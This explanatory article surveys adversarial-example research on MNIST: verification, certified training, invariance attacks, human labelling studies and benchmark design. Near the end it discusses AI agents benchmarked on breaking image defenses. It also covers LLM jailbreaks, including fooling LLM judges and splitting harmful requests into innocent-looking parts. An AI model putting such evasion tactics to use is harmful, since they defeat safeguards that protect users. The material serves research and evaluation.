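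Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested a network with fewer than 100 hidden units that classified 97% of digits correctly, along with an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten digits and each of its nine wrong labels, they used a solver to search for the smallest L-infinity change that would produce that label. The solver finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases, and in those cases adversarial training had raised the average change needed from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these were the smallest changes possible, weak attacks could not explain the improvement.

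Carlini and colleagues also argued that a defense that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, where a solver can expose the failure. Thresholding is a counterexample. It protects digits, so an exact solver would correctly confirm that it works on MNIST, but it would still fail on photographs.

Solvers soon handled larger networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passed the problem to a standard optimiser. They first calculated ranges with a fast method and refined them only where a unit was still undecided, which let them verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. They were also the first to calculate the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier. At ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the digits and proved that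 none existed for the rest.

### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Wong and Kolter were among the first to train networks for it, in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). They replaced each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative with a triangle containing all its possible inputs and outputs. This made finding the worst allowed change a linear problem, and they could bound its solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified network.

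Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had an error rate of 4.11% under PGD at ε = 0.1, and they proved that no attack within that budget could raise it above 5.82%. For an ordinarily trained network, the same method could not prove any limit below 100%. They remarked that thresholding is a reasonable defense on MNIST, and they also tried the harder Fashion-MNIST, where the proved limit was 34.53% at the same budget.

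*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its method, AD-CERT, combines the IBP loss with adversarial examples, whose target probabilities come from a second, adversarially trained network. The table compares certified accuracies. The second row is a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, retrained by Gowal and colleagues, and the last is SortNet, which has a special architecture without ReLUs.

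| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | 94.2% | – | – |
| Later version, 2018 | 97.0% | 73.1% | 20.8% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 97.8% | 92.0% | 32.0% |
| IBP, later improved and retuned | 98.3% | 93.8% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.5% | 94.0% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 98.1% | 93.4% | 40.4% |

Networks can be certified on MNIST with little loss of accuracy. The AD-CERT network for ε = 0.3 classifies 98.9% of clean digits correctly, and its 94.6% accuracy under AutoAttack is within a percentage point of its true robust accuracy. Certification reduces accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, where SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy in the table, misclassifies 45% of clean photographs. The best uncertified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack, nearly twice the highest certified accuracy in the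 table.

Progress on photographs has also been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that comparing methods at one setting each can mislead, because every method can trade some clean accuracy for more certified accuracy. When they tuned the methods across the whole range, they found that many published settings were poorly chosen and that recent advances were smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. The table is consistent with this on CIFAR-10, where improving and retuning IBP added about three points and AD-CERT added only about half a point more.

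Ordinary adversarial training rarely produces a network whose robustness a verifier can prove or disprove in a reasonable time. Melis and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way that kept 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. Their verifier couldn't determine whether the network was robust on any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be as robust as its accuracy under attack suggests, but this remains unproven.

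### Black and white pixels also make proofs easier

The property that makes thresholding work also suits IBP. Consider two ReLUs, one after the other, applied to a single pixel:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-x)\big)$$

With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can range from 0 to 0.3. The inner ReLU then ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and the outer one is always 0. A white pixel can range from 0.7 to 1, which makes the inner ReLU always 0 and the outer one always 0.4. In both cases the outer ReLU has only one possible value, so after two layers the attack on that pixel no longer affects the calculation and can't cause any slack later.

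A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the function's output for that pixel can be anything from 0 to 0.4. An MNIST digit has only about 47 pixels in the middle of the range, but photographs have many. Digits therefore allow a simple solution that photographs don't, although certified networks may not compute this exact function.

### Two digits that become one

An invariance attack exploits the assumption behind these proofs that changes within the budget never change the correct label. The attacker stays within the budget but alters the image until people read a different digit, while the model keeps its original answer.

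A thresholded classifier gives the clearest example. Suppose an image shows a 1, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4. The attacker raises the pixels where a 4 would have its other strokes from 0 to 0.4, and lowers the existing stroke from 1 to 0.6. A person now sees a grey 4. Thresholding at 0.5 turns the new strokes back to 0 and the old one back to 1, so the network receives the same image as before and has to label both images a 1, however good it is.

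*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows several pairs of digits that look quite different to a person but become identical after thresholding. Thresholding removes faint noise, but it also removes faint strokes that help determine which digit the image shows.

### How researchers made the images

Jacobsen's group extended this work in a second paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by looking for images of this kind that would work against any robust model. Their algorithm doesn't use a target model. For each test digit, it searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class. To find a close match, it tries rotating the training digits by up to 20°, shifting them by up to six pixels, slanting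 them and resizing them.

For the L-infinity norm, the algorithm moves each pixel of the test digit as far towards the matching digit as the budget allows. It imitates only certain digits, for example always turning a 1 into a 7 or a 4, because this gave more convincing results.

For the L0 norm, the algorithm marks the pixels that differ by more than half the range and groups them into clusters. Often only one cluster matters. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the attacker has to remove the left side of the loops but doesn't need to copy the slightly different bottom stroke. The algorithm tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model to judge which result looks most like the new digit. This step halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels.

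One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Images on which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
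| L-infinity, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

People were not simply careless. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

Some of the automatic figures may be a little too high. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes out of 100 for the L0 attack and 14 for the L-infinity attack at ε = 0.3, while its table gives 55% and 21%. The larger numbers probably include images where the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% agreed on it. The hand-made images don't have this problem, and they show that the algorithm missed many possible changes, particularly at ε = 0.4.

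The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense in terms of contrast. An attacker with budget ε can draw new strokes with brightness up to ε and fade old ones down to 1 − ε. At ε = 0.3, the new strokes are less than half as bright as the faded old ones (0.3 against 0.7). At ε = 0.4, they are two-thirds as bright (0.4 against 0.6), and a person reading the digit can easily take both for ink.

### How the robust models did

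Tramèr and colleagues tested several models on the automatically generated images that people had labeled differently from the originals. The table shows how often each model agreed with the new human label.

| Model | L0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

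The adversarially trained network was not claimed to be robust to L0 changes or at ε = 0.4, so only its middle result shows a failure within its threat model. Binary ABS's 60% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.4 had looked impressive. But on the 37 images at that budget that people read as a different digit from the original, it almost always gave the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that training a model to resist small changes makes it worse at noticing meaningful ones. The evidence at ε = 0.3 is weak, because it comes from 21 images and the undefended network classified only about seven of them correctly. In the 2019 test, a different undefended network was wrong on every successful L-infinity image, as were most of the robust models. The gap between the undefended and robust models at ε = 0.4 is more convincing.

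In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated images at that ε, including the unsuccessful ones, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.) On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

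A network that never changes its answer would produce almost exactly these numbers, since people changed theirs on 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. If a network is certified on a digit, and someone finds an image within the budget that people read as another digit, the certificate guarantees that the network gets that image wrong.

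### Why the test set doesn't reveal the problem

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple artificial dataset to explain how a network can ignore such large changes and still classify ordinary digits well. One feature, $x_1$, is either −½ or +½, and the true class depends only on its sign. A second feature, $x_2$, is either −1 or +1. In general, $x_2$ is almost unrelated to the class, but in the cleaned-up dataset the two nearly always agree.

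A classifier that uses only $x_2$ gets nearly every test example right, and no change below 1 can alter its prediction, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99 is nearly perfect. Yet an attacker can reverse $x_1$, and with it the true class, with a change of slightly more than ½, and the classifier's prediction will stay the same.

MNIST has features of this type. For example, an 8 tends to have more bright pixels than other digits, and this holds under quite large changes, although nobody would define an 8 that way. The digits are also centred, upright and nearly black and white, so even a much larger test set collected the same way might contain none of the ambiguous images that would expose the mistake.

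Rotating and shifting the digits during training makes such shortcuts less reliable. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, their adversarially trained networks agreed with people more often. But those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Would a smaller budget solve it?

An obvious objection is that a budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is too high. If ε is smaller than the smallest change that turns a given digit into another, no invariance attack exists within the budget, and a certificate for that digit shows that the network classifies it correctly throughout the budget. At ε = 0.1, any strokes an attacker adds can be only a ninth as bright as the faded originals, so they are unlikely to change which digit people see. The 98.5% certified accuracy at that budget is probably a fair measure of the network's robustness.

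A small budget, however, leaves out many harmless changes. A person can still read a digit after someone lightens the whole background by 0.2, but a certificate for 0.1 doesn't cover that image. No single budget can include every harmless change and exclude every meaningful one, because the L-infinity norm measures both in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always separates harmless changes from meaningful ones is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one example of each digit would be enough to classify any image, since the nearest example would always have the right label.

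Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes much easier to confuse than others, so a perturbation budget that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

Tramèr and colleagues make the stronger objection that training with even a small perturbation budget does harm. They trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the invariance images made at 0.3 and 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it was already more likely than the undefended network to miss a real change of digit at 0.3.

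A certificate at 0.1 still holds, because the test images lay outside that budget. But the result suggests that training for robustness has a side effect that certified accuracy can't measure, though the evidence again comes from a few dozen images of one kind.

### What this means for 0.3

A perfect classifier would have less than 100% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, although researchers usually assume otherwise. Robust accuracy counts a digit as a failure if any allowed change to the image changes the classifier's label, even if people would also read the changed image as a different digit. People saw a different digit in 26% of the hand-made images at ε = 0.3. A classifier that always agreed with them would also change its answer on those images, so its robust accuracy would be at most about 74%. At ε = 0.4, the limit would be about 12%.

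The 74% figure is rough because it depends on about 50 images and one person's skill at altering them. A better artist would probably lower it. But it is well below the 94% that the best networks have been proved to reach, so that 94% must include digits for which the network keeps its original label after a change that should alter it. Differences of a few tenths of a point between competing methods at 0.3 are therefore weak evidence of progress.

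The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 seems to have a wider safety margin than the usual MNIST budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, could reliably fool people about CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, neither human study tested a budget below 0.3, so the largest safe budget for digits is still unknown.

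## How should a testbed be chosen, and does MNIST still have a place?

MNIST is still useful for rejecting weak defenses with little compute and for finding out why a defense works, but a high score on it is poor evidence that the defense will work on other datasets. Researchers have warned against relying on MNIST alone since 2017, but they disagree about how useful it still is. The usual argument for keeping it is that a method that fails on an easy dataset won't succeed on a hard one. That is often true, but MNIST isn't easier than other datasets in every respect.

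### Testing on more than one dataset

Carlini and Wagner ended their study of ten detectors by advising researchers to test every new defense on several datasets. They had found that defenses tested only on MNIST typically either didn't classify CIFAR-10 images accurately even without an attacker, missed even FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, or were easier to evade there than the other defenses in the study. They thought CIFAR-10 was hard enough in 2017 but that researchers might need ImageNet as defenses improved.

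Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to release their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after the two contacted the designers, so they had to rebuild those seven. Without the code, other researchers cannot quickly test a defense on photographs, which makes a narrow choice of dataset harder to correct.

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist of common mistakes. Almost all of its items concern the attack or the threat model, and none names a dataset. This makes sense for a list of mistakes that can invalidate a claim, since a defense that fails on photographs may still work on digits as its designers claimed. They do ask researchers to state whether a defense applies only to images and, if it doesn't, to consider trying it on another kind of data, such as audio. By the same reasoning, researchers who test only on digits should limit their robustness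 claims to digits.

### Testing the attack

Carlini used a toy cipher to explain why beating existing attacks proves little. The cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker breaks it by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is no safer. Carlini estimated in 2018 that well over half of some 200 defense papers had already described defenses that stopped attackers who used only existing methods, so another such defense added nothing.

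Adaptive attacks are also easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen published defenses. They read each paper for reasons the defense might be vulnerable, designed a loss that gradient descent could follow, and revised it after each failed attempt. Several of the defenses' designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but the new attacks still broke many of the defenses.

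Some checks can expose a failing attack without any knowledge of the defense. For example, Carlini and colleagues point out that the median MNIST digit is less than 9 away, in the L2 norm, from some image with a different label. An accurate classifier labels those two images differently, so a claim that the median digit needs a larger change to fool it must be wrong. The DeepFool attack needed a median change of 9.0 to fool the adversarially trained MNIST network, so a researcher who had run only DeepFool could have noticed that something was wrong with the attack.

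Such checks matter because researchers rarely repeat each other's tests. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one re-tested earlier defenses.

### Choosing a realistic attacker

Even a good attack run on several datasets can still test something no attacker would do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most defense papers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They asked researchers who claim a security purpose to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would be bound by the limits in their threat model.

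They sorted attackers by what they can submit to the classifier. The examples in the table are mostly theirs:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can notice | The usual justification for small budgets |
| A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems normal to a person | A television advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
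| Anything with the required content | Malware that still does its job |
| Anything at all | A spoken command to a voice assistant when nobody else is listening |

The usual MNIST threat model doesn't fit any of these rows. People can easily see pixel changes of 0.3, so the attacker isn't trying to hide them. But an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable could also rotate it or flip a few pixels, which the threat model excludes. For example, if a machine reads handwritten amounts on cheques, a fraudster who writes the cheque can choose any pen and handwriting, and has no reason to keep each pixel within 0.3 of an earlier version.

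Carlini and colleagues argue that any robust classifier should at least withstand changes within a norm limit. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two positions are evidently close. The argument for norm limits works if a realistic attacker can also make small changes. For example, someone who can crop a video of a boxing match can also alter its pixels slightly. The argument works less well for malware, where a small change to the file might stop the program from running.

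Carlini and colleagues list two reasons besides security to study adversarial examples. The first is to find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. The second is to measure how far classifiers are from human abilities. MNIST suits this purpose best, since people read digits almost perfectly and the comparison doesn't require a plausible attacker.

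### How RobustBench chooses what to rank

In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues presented a leaderboard that ranked classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, but not on MNIST. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also had a ranking for L2 changes of up to 0.5, and all three datasets had rankings for ordinary image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

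To be admitted, a classifier has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, which excludes classifiers that round their inputs.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image, which excludes randomised defenses.
- It must not run an optimisation search each time it classifies an image, which excludes Defense-GAN and ABS.

Croce and colleagues wanted to use the same attacks on every entry, but these kinds of defense usually need attacks designed for each one. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

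The second rule goes against some earlier advice. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work, because the dropout detector had been the hardest to evade. But *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying, and that defenses often don't need it. If a randomised classifier misclassifies an altered image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

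The first rule would exclude an ordinary network with thresholded inputs, but not the network from the 2017 MNIST challenge, whose learned filters still have usable gradients. An admission rule can therefore exclude a known trick that somebody builds in by hand, but may not exclude the same trick when a network learns it in training. Using a dataset on which the trick doesn't work would prevent both cases.

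Each leaderboard entry faces AutoAttack, which includes three gradient-based attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack reduced one model's robust accuracy from the 52.4% its designers had reported to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop, a sign that the gradient attacks were failing. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues then run their own adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

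Croce and colleagues also wanted to stop researchers from testing every new attack on the same few networks. Many had used only two well-known defended models for each dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On one of these CIFAR-10 models, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 points. Differences this small may show only that an attack suits that one network, so RobustBench provides more than 80 models for testing attacks. They still warn that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use in practice.

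### The case for keeping MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh knew that thresholding made MNIST easy to defend against L-infinity attacks, but concluded that the dataset "should not be abandoned as a benchmark just yet". Their networks reached only about 50% robust accuracy against attacks in three norms at once. They doubted that current defenses would scale to harder tasks if they couldn't handle all three norms on such a simple dataset.

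Schott and colleagues would instead call MNIST solved once a model had at least 99% accuracy on clean digits and could be fooled only by images that looked to people like a mixture of two digits. The adversarially trained network failed the second condition because many of the changes that fooled it made no sense as handwriting. Their own ABS model came much closer to meeting the standard.

This standard is incomplete, however, because it covers only changes that make a model switch labels. In later tests, ABS and Binary ABS often kept their original label after the image had changed enough that human readers saw a different digit. To solve MNIST, a model would also have to change its label when people do.

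MNIST is also unusually useful for explaining experimental results. Researchers could read the thresholding off the challenge network's weights, and on small networks they could find the smallest adversarial change exactly. A small group of volunteers was enough to show that some changes within the perturbation budget had altered the digit itself. All of this would be much harder with ImageNet. Much of the evidence against MNIST as a benchmark came from experiments that its simplicity made practical.

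### Does failure on an easy dataset count more than success?

MNIST might be more useful for ruling out defenses than for confirming them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 new defenses would work on photographs, and that 9 of those 10 pass a test on MNIST, but so do 45 of the other 90. A defense that passes then has a 17% chance of working on photographs (9 out of 54), not much more than the 10% it started with. A defense that fails has a 2% chance (1 out of 46).

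Passing a test is more informative when the test is harder to pass for the wrong reasons. If a stronger attack cuts the number of undeserved passes from 45 to 15, a defense that passes has a 38% chance of deserving it. The history of MNIST defenses suggests that such attacks could remove many bad ideas with little effort. Of the seventeen defenses discussed earlier, proper attacks broke eleven on MNIST itself, so rejecting them didn't require tests on photographs.

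The argument assumes that a method good enough for photographs will nearly always pass on MNIST. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- Some methods need richer data. Croce and colleagues found that extra training data gave CIFAR-10 models a clear advantage, whereas on MNIST the benefit of more digits levels off well before the full training set. A method that works by making use of more images could look worthless on MNIST.
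- Some defenses have a larger effect on photographs, as the dropout detector did in relative terms.
- The usual budget penalises good judgement, because a classifier that notices when a digit has really changed gets a lower score than one that stubbornly keeps its original labels.

Even Tramèr and Boneh's main example is open to this objection. When trained to resist perturbations in several norms at once, their networks lost more accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, partly because thresholding interfered with training. MNIST was probably harder in this respect for a reason that doesn't apply to photographs. Failure on MNIST is a good reason to look for a better training method, but it isn't strong evidence that the same method will fail on photographs.

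Researchers should look for the cause of a failure on MNIST before counting it against a method. If an attack reveals that a defense only hid its gradients, the defense will probably fail on other datasets too. If the cause is thresholding or an excessive perturbation budget, the failure is much weaker evidence about how the method would perform on photographs.

### MNIST in recent papers

Researchers still use MNIST, often alongside harder datasets. In 2026, Melis and colleagues reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST at perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. Nearly all MNIST digits can now be certified at 0.1, which leaves little room for a new method to improve on earlier results.

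Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) also kept the 0.3 budget for MNIST in *AutoAdvExBench*, calling it a standard value. They built a collection of published defenses to test whether AI agents can break them. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defense papers with public code, but got the code from only 46 to run. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, so their tests would be hard to repeat on a second dataset today.

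### Easy tests in AI safety research

*AutoAdvExBench* also shows that the problem of easy testbeds isn't confined to images. It tests agents, which are language models that can write and run code. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and succeeds if it returns altered images that cut the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark includes 51 real implementations and 24 teaching exercises, which are the same kinds of defense rewritten to be as simple as possible.

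The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models looked almost equally capable on the exercises, but Opus 4 succeeded more than twice as often on real defenses. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but they are still good evidence that one test can be a poor substitute for another.

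In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke only 13 of the 24 exercises, while the older Sonnet 3.5 broke 18. Yet Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 real defenses, about twice as many as Sonnet 3.5. Anyone who had used the exercises to screen out weaker agents would have rejected the one that did better on real defenses. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers shouldn't rely too heavily on failure at an easy test.

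Much of the difficulty of attacking real defenses came from their code. Sonnet 3.7 got only 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and could compute gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The exercises didn't require this work. Carlini and colleagues conclude that, in tests of dangerous capabilities, tidy exercises may mislead about what a model could do to a real system.

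Choosing a testbed is even harder for attacks on language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the old image problems with newer ones such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Researchers can state exactly what counts as a small change to an image and a wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition and a jailbreak can be any text. Automatic searches for attacks also work less well on text, and people still often find better ones by hand.

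The results are harder to measure too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can be wrong and attackers can fool it. If a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a second group may not be able to test the same system.

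Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state in their papers whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. For advancing understanding, they favour narrow, well-defined problems like robustness to small pixel changes, because researchers can measure progress on them. They argue that if the field can't solve these problems, it has little hope of solving broader ones.

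Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that limits on pixel changes were always a simplification and researchers are now right to study real attackers directly. Some people expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent, because a model should never give instructions for making explosives, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but never for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that harmful information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

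The MNIST experience supports their call for precise problems but also shows a risk in it. Because the MNIST threat model was precise, researchers could discover that the challenge network was robust within it and then find out why. The same precision also allowed training to produce a solution that worked only for that dataset and norm. A defense against jailbreaks of a fixed length, for example, could be similarly narrow.

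### Five checks for a testbed

Each of these checks would have exposed a failure that researchers later documented on MNIST.

1. Try the simplest trick that the data allow. On MNIST, that means thresholding the digits and training an ordinary network. This alone gave Schott and colleagues' network much of the L-infinity robustness of an adversarially trained one, so a new defense should clearly beat it under the same attacks.

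2. Use a second dataset that lacks the property that might be helping. The kernel density detector, for example, made digits harder to attack but was useless on CIFAR-10. Choosing a harder dataset isn't enough, since black-and-white outlines of clothes are harder to recognise than full pictures but easier to defend. Blurring the digits is a cheap first step.

3. Try changes that the defense wasn't trained to resist. Flipping a few pixels was often enough to fool the robust MNIST network. Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations, shifts, common corruptions and random noise for any defense that is supposed to be robust in general. Researchers shouldn't train on these changes if they want to use them as a test.

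4. Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it works on an undefended model. Defensive distillation passed its original tests on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then fell to a slightly modified attack, so a second dataset is no substitute for this check.

5. Ask people what the altered images show. A network with a high certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4 disagreed with human readers about most of the digits that a researcher had altered by hand. No stronger attack could have revealed this, because the network's answers weren't changing.
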